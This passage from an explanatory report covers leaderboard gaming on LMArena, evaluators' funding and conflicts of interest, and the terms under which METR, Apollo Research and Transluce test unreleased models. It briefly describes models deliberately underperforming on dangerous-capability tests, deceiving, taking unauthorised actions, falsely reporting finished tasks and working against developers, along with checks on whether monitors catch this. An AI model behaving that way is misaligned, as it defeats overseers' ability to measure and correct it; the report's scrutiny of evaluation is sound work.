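| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the copies had become better at answering Arena's prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. The experiment can't show how much any real developer gained, because nobody outside those companies knows how they used the data.

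The team also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were affected only slightly more often (88–89%) than proprietary ones (80%). Dropping models from battles can make their old scores misleading. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a model that left early would get no credit for doing well on the additional ones. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure its size on Arena.

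### Luck, taste and real improvement

If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, their scores will still differ because votes are noisy. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, the expected error is about 20 points. A developer that tests one version has an expected error of zero, so it can rank lower than an equally good competitor because it tested fewer versions.

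Ten points is a realistic standard error, because Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes gives a standard error of about 11 points when the opponents are evenly matched. Cohere's researchers also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, so a developer shouldn't be able to choose which score to publish.

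New votes correct for this kind of luck, because a version that was lucky in the old votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the new ones. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected error disappears at once. If it adds an equal number of new votes to the old ones, about half of the error remains. Arena doesn't state in its policy which method it uses, but it can discard old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason in its changelog.

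In practice, developers test versions that differ. Suppose the ten versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same 10-point standard error. The highest score will then be about 34 points above the average version, and about four-fifths of that lead will remain however many new votes are cast, because voters prefer that version to the average one.

The value of the surviving lead depends on why voters prefer the chosen version. It may give more accurate answers, in which case private testing helped the developer release a better product, or it may use more emojis and flattery. Fresh votes can't show which is true, since the new voters have much the same taste as the old ones. A bank that wants accurate summaries of contracts would gain nothing from emojis and flattery. Meta's customised Llama 4 is the clearest example of the danger, although part of the harm came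 from Meta presenting the score alongside a different public model.

### Arena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company accepted some of the recommendations and disputed most of the main claims.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models get less than 9% of the data | Open models of all kinds make up 40.9% | The two sides nearly agree. The paper's figures for all open models add up to 38.6% |
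| Testing many versions can add about 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Convincing for luck, but not for tuning to voters' taste |
| Identical copies got different scores | Their margins of error overlap | True, but a developer could still keep the higher score |
| Large developers get special treatment | Anyone may test as many versions as Arena has room for, and Cohere tested nine | Fair only if every developer knew this |
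| The policy was unstated | Rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024 | Partly right |
| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test was Arena-Hard with an AI judge, not Arena with human voters | Correct, so the gain on Arena itself is unknown |
| Some developers' models appear far more often | The best models appear more often to give visitors a better experience | This explains the inequality but doesn't remove it |

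Arena's case on the 100-point gain is stronger than the paper's. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these can't both come from the same spread of scores. Arena's own figure of 11 points is the gain expected from testing 50 equally good versions when each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

Arena's defence of the policy is weaker. The March 2024 policy of the research group that then ran the site (LMSYS, 2024) restricted the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But in its reply Arena also promised to state "explicitly" in future that developers could test several versions. This suggests that the old rules had left the point unclear, so a small laboratory may have entered one version without knowing it could enter ten.

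Arena also points out that Arena-Hard is a different test. The researchers relied on the 98.6% correlation between the two tests' scores across ordinary models. But that correlation could break down for a model trained on Arena's data, because the training could raise its Arena-Hard score more than its Arena score.

### What Arena changed

Arena changed its rules the following month. Any developer could test several versions of a model, and Arena would keep a public list of retired models (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the winner's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes cast after its release. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that had been tested anonymously, however many versions there were, but it now requires only "enough" fresh votes instead of a stated number.

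The company also made it harder to repeat what Meta did. A developer that wants an early-access model to have a score at launch must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. It must make that model public within two weeks, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs from the one tested.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers withdraw unreleased models and test as many as the system can handle. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include a private one. It shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

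Arena has also become vaguer about its own data. In 2025 it promised to release every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, it mentions only "a fraction" of its data. It does publish the ranking code and has released the full history of its past leaderboards, which outsiders can use to study the method and spot sudden changes. But they would need all the votes behind a particular score to recalculate it.

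An easier improvement would be to print next to each score how many versions the developer tested. Readers could then estimate the effect of luck. The researchers recommended something similar, but Arena's policy doesn't require it.

### From student project to $3.1 billion

Arena first ran on grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, the same month the paper appeared, and it has since grown very fast.

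| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million in December 2025 |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million by June 2026 |

Arena's chief executive announced $100 million in annualised revenue in a message to users (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*) and thanked them for more than 82 million votes. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, so Arena had not necessarily earned $100 million by June. Visitors use the site for free, and the company sells what it learns from them.

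Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round, according to LMArena (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and Salesforce, Dell and Andreessen Horowitz also took part, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of these investors have also invested in companies that Arena ranks. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. The investors are unlikely to all push for the same company to rank first, because their interests conflict, but they all benefit if developers keep buying from Arena.

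Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models. Customers pay by usage, and Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts they run. A limit on private testing would have lost Arena some goodwill among developers in 2025, and now it could also lower Arena's revenue if it reduced the testing that customers pay for.

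Arena says that companies can't pay for a place on the public leaderboard or to have a model removed from it, and nobody has published evidence that a customer has done either. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses data that ends in April 2025, before the paid service existed. Outsiders can check whether a public model stays on the leaderboard after a bad result, but they can't tell how much each developer pays or whether large customers get more help or more private battles than small ones.

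The company's newer leaderboards also give it more decisions to make. Agent Arena, which began in June 2026, ranks models on how they behave during longer tasks and doesn't rely on votes alone. One of its scores, for how well a model follows a user's corrections, used to reward a model for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them. In September Arena changed the formula to give credit for getting things right the first time, and noted that the newest models would benefit. The change is sensible and Arena explained it publicly, but it was expected to raise the scores of models made by Arena's own customers.

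Arena launched an Alignment Index on the day of its October funding announcement. The index measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These placings don't by themselves suggest favouritism, since OpenAI's models may behave better on these tasks. But OpenAI is an Arena customer, and a safety ranking needs more outside checking than a ranking of writing style because a mistake could matter more.

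Smaller competitors have copied the business model. Design Arena, which ranks AI systems on visual design, has about ten employees and had about 5.3 million users in August 2026. Most of its revenue comes from business customers, and developers pay it for private evaluations, launch-day tests and data on users' preferences, according to Sacra's *design arena*.

### Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Scale AI

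Besides subscriptions, Artificial Analysis sells private tests to companies that build AI products. Its founders say that nobody can pay to be listed on its website. They also describe a "mystery shopper" policy, under which staff buy access through accounts that don't carry the company's name, so that a supplier can't give them a faster or better version than ordinary customers get. This is a good safeguard, though outsiders have to trust that staff follow it. Outsiders can repeat the tests that use public questions, but doing so costs money, and small differences in settings can change the scores. Model developers helped draw up the list of risks that accompanied Artificial Analysis's safety index.

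Vals AI is a start-up that tests models on professional work such as law, finance and tax. It sells evaluation services to companies and, for some benchmarks, licenses a set of practice questions. It calculates the published ranking from a different set that it keeps private. A paying customer can therefore practise on similar questions but shouldn't see the ones used for the ranking. Outsiders can judge the public examples but can't confirm that the private set never leaves the company.

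Vals has also let companies withdraw. LexisNexis withdrew its product from a comparison of legal AI tools that Vals published in February 2025. The report disclosed the withdrawal, whereas Arena does not tell the public when a developer withdraws an unreleased model.

Scale AI has a more direct tie to a developer. It sells training data and evaluation services to AI companies and publishes the SEAL leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI development at Meta while keeping a seat on Scale's board. Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control. But Scale ranks Meta's models against those of Meta's competitors, and Scale's value depends partly on the success of Meta, which is also a customer.

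Scale keeps many of its questions secret to prevent contamination. It also set a rule that a model could appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encountered the questions, because a developer could record them during a test and train on them afterwards. These measures protect the questions from developers but offer less protection against Scale itself, whose staff write or commission the questions and mark the answers. A competitor that suspected Scale of favouring Meta would need to see the questions to prove it, but showing them would spoil the test.

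## Donors, staff ties and conflict-of-interest rules at safety evaluators

In autumn 2026, critics argued that METR was too close to AI developers to judge them, pointing to its donors' investments and its staff's marriages, friendships and former jobs. METR has no developer among its owners or customers, whereas Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI and Arena ranks models made by its own customers.

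### METR's money and free tokens

METR refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees, including gifts that those employees direct someone else to make. Without the rule on employees, a developer's staff, who often own shares in the company, could fund the people assessing it.

The donors METR names include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street have also donated, and METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on one donor. METR may keep some funding details private by design, since its staff sort information about funding and relationships with AI labs into six levels, from public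 to highly restricted, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

METR's free tokens continue an older practice. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR acknowledged receiving computing credits and non-public access from companies. Free tokens save METR money, as a cash gift would, but a developer has more power over METR through its control of access to unreleased models. If a developer withdrew $1 million a year in free tokens, for example, an evaluator could ask its donors for that sum and buy the same access to any public model, but no donor could replace early access to an unreleased one.

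*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them back. The study examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the resources behind it were never more than partly independent. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep running tests.

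### What METR's donors own

METR's rule on donations covers developers and their employees, but not people who have invested in developers. At least two of METR's sources of money are linked to early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder behind one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded another, Schmidt Sciences, with his wife. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, with Tallinn as the lead investor. The announcement doesn't show how much either man invested or what he owns now.

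Moskovitz's link to METR is less clear. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds the organisations that fund METR. METR's list of donors doesn't include Good Ventures. Its money could reach METR through pooled funds, which combine gifts from several donors, but Bass doesn't show that it does. Bass also wrote that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which contradicts METR's account of its income.

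A donor's investments can influence an evaluator even if the donor never contacts it. Suppose a foundation owns $7 billion of a developer's stock and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $70 million, equal to 14 years of its grants to the evaluator. An evaluator that knows this might hesitate to publish such a report. But the foundation may care far more about preventing a catastrophe than about the share price, and that may be why it funds evaluators.

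Some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds, so they can no longer profit from the shares personally. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the funds will have less to give away if the stock falls.

According to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), the United Nations acknowledged similar conflicts of interest in September 2026 after Byline Times reported that members of a UN panel on AI had ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

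### The marriage, the shared office and effective altruism

Criticism of METR grew in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access, and named METR as an example. Under this proposal, METR might check companies' safety promises on the public's behalf, so people had more reason to ask who worked there.

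Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An employee had also just left Anthropic to work at METR.

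METR pointed to its funding policy and said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing rules out the most direct conflict, in which the investigator examined a company whose foundation their spouse already helped to run. It doesn't show whether the couple knew during the investigation that Christiano might join. If OpenAI approached Christiano only afterwards, the appointment can't have influenced the findings.

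To judge a potential conflict of interest, METR staff write down its full details, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published them. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test is broad enough to cover marriages, friendships and job offers without listing each one. But METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and many of them belong to the community that outsiders are worried about. The test also applies only to staff who work on an assessment, so it does not cover a donor's shares in Anthropic.

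Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw, since auditors are generally not supposed to check people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR could address the social ties by assigning different staff, but limiting Anthropic's power over its access would require a binding contract or a law.

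Critics of effective altruism make two opposing accusations against METR. One is that its staff exaggerate the danger of AI because they already believe it could be catastrophic. The other is that they play down the danger to protect companies that their friends work for and their donors own. Bass combines the two, arguing that talk of doom gives Anthropic publicity and encourages regulation that suits the company. Rules about shares and jobs can address only financial conflicts. The best remedy for shared beliefs is to bring in evaluators who don't hold them.

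METR's published work is some evidence against the claim that it protects Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, among other problems. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research.

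An evaluator afraid to offend Anthropic would probably not have published this review. But no evaluator without ties to Anthropic did the same review, so it can't show whether METR was slightly gentler than such an evaluator would have been. Researchers studying auditors in other industries have tested for such leniency by changing who pays the auditors.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

METR's test applies only to METR. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for any outside evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for judging their own independence, much as MLCommons' members write the tests for their own products.

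On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum followed it with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter applies only to embedded evaluators and is stricter in several respects.

| Subject | AEF-1 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator |
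| Payment | Covers payment that depends on the result | No payment or reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the companies |
| Equity | The evaluator discloses ownership stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | No specific rule beyond ownership of the evaluator |
| Employment | The evaluator states whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | No specific rule |
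| Disclosure | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator discloses conflicts and reduces them |
| Editorial freedom | The evaluator decides on scope, methods and how to present the results | The evaluator has full editorial control, apart from limited redactions |
| Access | At least open-ended queries, with enough time and computing power | The same access as highly privileged employees |

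The letter's payment condition would prevent a company like Arena from becoming an embedded evaluator. A large consulting firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator, could also find the condition hard to meet.

The signatories also want developers to embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. They ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues even if an evaluator's conclusions are unflattering. Guaranteed funding would help an evaluator that takes fees. METR already has donors, so losing access is a bigger threat to it than losing funding.

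More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and Transluce later put the number above 200. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, all in a personal capacity. The letter is not binding, and the signatories call for someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these.

Anthropic adopted its own condition the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. If Anthropic applied the operational part literally, no evaluator could fully meet it, because nobody can study an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's help.

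### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two critiques of the forum. The earlier one, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. People also move between these organisations. The head of Guidelight, a forum member, used to work for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which helps to fund METR. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

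Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had this relationship with the groups that checked them for pollution. The map doesn't show how strong each tie is, so a small grant from years ago and a large one that pays most of an evaluator's salaries would both appear as connections. The overlap between evaluators may matter more, because two reports that reach the same conclusion are less reassuring if the evaluators share donors and advisers. This weakens the case for hiring several evaluators from the same circle.

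The later critique, by Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, deals with AEF-1 itself.

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. The question doesn't cover past or future jobs, so someone who left the developer last week or expects to join it next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives three examples.

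One of the evaluators on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the question didn't require it. The case shows a gap in the checklist but doesn't show that METR tried to hide anything. It is harder to say whether the evaluator should have worked on the assessment at all, because the prospect of a job gives someone a reason to please the company they are assessing.

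Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and METR credits him, among others, for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's checklist for that report doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o. Asking both men about their work in the previous few years would have revealed these ties.

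AEF-1 bars the developer being assessed from controlling the evaluator, but it does not explicitly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still evaluate OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority investor often can't. Still, a harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, so readers should know about the investment.

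Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company she works for. She then offers him a job there. None of the checklist's specific questions would cover this case. A relative's interest can also take forms other than shares, as Christiano's board seat shows.

An evaluator that hopes a developer will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosing the conflict doesn't remove that reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer couldn't easily restrict access if it disliked the questions. This would be only a partial remedy, because the developer could still choose a different evaluator for the next review.

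An evaluator can also complete the checklist without finding out whether its donors own shares in the developer. Of the objections, this one applies most to METR, because it has links to early investors in Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman is right about the specific questions, but some of his conclusions go too far, because AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A pending job offer from the developer is clearly relevant, so an evaluator that hid one would breach the standard even if it answered every specific question truthfully. But people filling in forms tend to answer only the questions they are asked. A busy evaluator may not think of a consulting job that ended two years ago, or may decide that it no longer matters.

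He also contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page on conflicts of interest from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. That comparison is a little unfair, since much of AEF-1 is about access, computing power and methods. His complaint that AEF-1's 39 references omit the large literature on conflicts of interest is more serious, because other fields have already dealt with most of these gaps.

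### One evaluator under two sets of rules

Suppose Dana works for a small evaluation company that is partly funded by grants, and she is assessing a model from developer A. The table compares AEF-1's specific questions with the rules of some scientific journals and of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, which jointly write medical guidelines.

| Tie | AEF-1's specific questions | Rules in science and medicine |
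|---|---|---|
| Dana left developer A 14 months ago | Not covered | Disclose. The journal PNAS covers the previous 48 months |
| Dana is discussing a new job with A | Not covered | Disclose in the Nature journals, which cover anticipated employment |
| Dana's sister owns shares in A | Not covered, on Bak-Coleman's reading | Varies |
| A's rival B owns 10% of Dana's company | Disclose | A guideline panellist with a tie to a competitor may join the discussion but not vote |
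| The company's main donor owns shares in A | Not covered, on Bak-Coleman's reading | Authors usually name the donor, but not the donor's investments |

If Dana's company answers only the specific questions, it will disclose one of these five ties. Under METR's test, it would have to consider the three ties that concern Dana personally, but its wording doesn't cover the company's owners or donors. AEF-1's general requirement could cover all five if the company recognises them as relevant.

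The journals are stricter than AEF-1 about past and future jobs, but not about donors' investments, so Bak-Coleman is asking for more on investments than scientists usually demand of each other. AEF-1 is stricter about control. A drug company can run its own trial and publish it in a medical journal if it discloses its role, whereas an AI developer that controlled its evaluator would fail AEF-1. But evaluators use AEF-1 to support the claim that they are independent, and journals don't certify that about their authors, so it is reasonable to expect evaluators to look further into a person's ties.

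### A small pool of experts

Defenders of the evaluators usually argue that the field is small, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave nobody competent to do the work. METR even advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs.

Suppose 200 people are able to judge a frontier developer's safety case, and 120 of them have worked for a developer in the past four years. A ban on recent employees would leave 80 people to be shared among all the nonprofits, companies and government institutes that need them. Requiring people to disclose recent jobs would leave all 200 available. The shortage of experts is therefore a good argument against banning people with ties to developers, but not against making them disclose those ties. If AEF-1 included a question about work for developers in the past four years, each evaluator could answer it in a few minutes.

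Readers who know about a conflict still can't tell from the disclosure how far to discount the findings, as with Iterate.ai's ranking of its competitors. This weakens another defence, that readers can make up their own minds once they know about a conflict. Disclosure helps even less when an evaluator is embedded in a company, because most readers can't check evidence from inside it, whereas a sceptical reader of an ordinary paper may be able to repeat the experiment.

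The cardiologists' voting rule is a sensible compromise. An evaluator who left OpenAI last year could explain to colleagues how OpenAI trains its models, while someone without that tie decided the conclusions and argued with OpenAI over redactions. An evaluator discussing a job with the company could stop work on the assessment until the talks ended. A small evaluation organisation would sometimes have to delay a report or borrow staff from another one, which is a real problem when a developer plans to release a model within weeks.

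Donors' investments need a different rule, because METR can't ask a foundation to step aside for one report. METR could publish the size of each large gift and ask large donors whether they or their main backers own shares in the companies it assesses. Some donors might refuse to answer, and METR would then have to either turn down their money or accept an incomplete list of donors' shareholdings.

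## Access to unreleased models and control over what evaluators publish

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to study an unreleased model. The developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long and with what background information, and whether to invite the evaluator back. Any of these decisions can change the findings, even if the developer never asks for changes to the report.

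METR's record suggests how much evaluators depend on developers' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download. The list includes no report on an American company's model that METR tested without the company's involvement.

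Evaluators are often short of time as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If each attempt takes an hour and the developer allows 20 at a time, that takes more than six days. An evaluator with only three days would miss the danger about a quarter of the time, and could honestly report that the model never succeeded in its tests.

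### What each level of access can show

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues try to define it. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and define three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
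|---|---|---|
| No access before release | The public product | What the product does with its safeguards on, once it is too late to affect the release |
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and minimal background information | That a danger exists, if the evaluator sees it. A failure proves little |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible answer, and substantial information | How close the model came to succeeding, and where the developer's own tests have gaps |
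| AL3 (white-box) | Full internal data, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | Whether a hidden ability appears after more training. This is the best basis for ruling a danger out |

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a multiple-choice test about growing dangerous viruses, and the model gets most of the answers wrong. With AL1 access, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is holding back. With AL2 access, the evaluator can see the probability the model gave to each answer. A model that gave the right answer 45% and the wrong answer it chose 50% is much more worrying than one that gave them 5% and 90%. With AL3 access, the evaluator can train the model to try its best and repeat the test. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge.

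Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. They say any of the three may count as appropriate under the code. A developer could therefore argue that it had complied by offering only AL1, which is little more than a chat window, although Charnock and colleagues recommend AL1 only for minor updates and low-risk models.

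Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Answer probabilities can reveal a model's size to a competitor, and an evaluator who can switch off a model's refusals could misuse the model. Evaluators who work with several companies, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI, may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

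### Publication rights before the embedded programmes

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI checked their drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. If OpenAI rejected a report, the tester might therefore have been unable to tell the public which clause had prevented publication.

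OpenAI may have used this power only for small changes. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato says the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models in early 2026. None of the four could block the report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication. METR also let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings.

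METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A business choosing between two developers' models would have found those comparisons useful.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Until recently, evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but developers often use a model internally long before that. Apollo Research argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

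On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The two companies have since kept their pledges to different degrees.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take none. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
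| Scope | Risk assessment, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A separate task for each evaluator, agreed in advance |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Delay | No known fixed period. METR published its first assessment a week after its stay ended | OpenAI can request a delay. Transluce's published terms give no maximum |
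| Termination | Anthropic can revoke access at any time, according to Gyges | Not covered in Transluce's published terms |

Six METR employees can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

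OpenAI divided the work among three organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers' intentions and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test the monitors. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, which cover behaviour such as deception.

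Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but is further from an independent audit than the other three projects.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce employees who take part need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which supports the critics quoted by NPR.

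Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The committee will receive the full findings, but the public wouldn't learn if the internal model was more deceptive than the released ones.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its own work essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, for example from logs. This would apply if an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

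OpenAI wants delays so that it has time to fix problems before publication, one of the principles for outside assessors described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly allow software makers the same kind of delay, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before there is a fix. But if the delay ran past a model's release, people would start using the model without knowing about the flaw.

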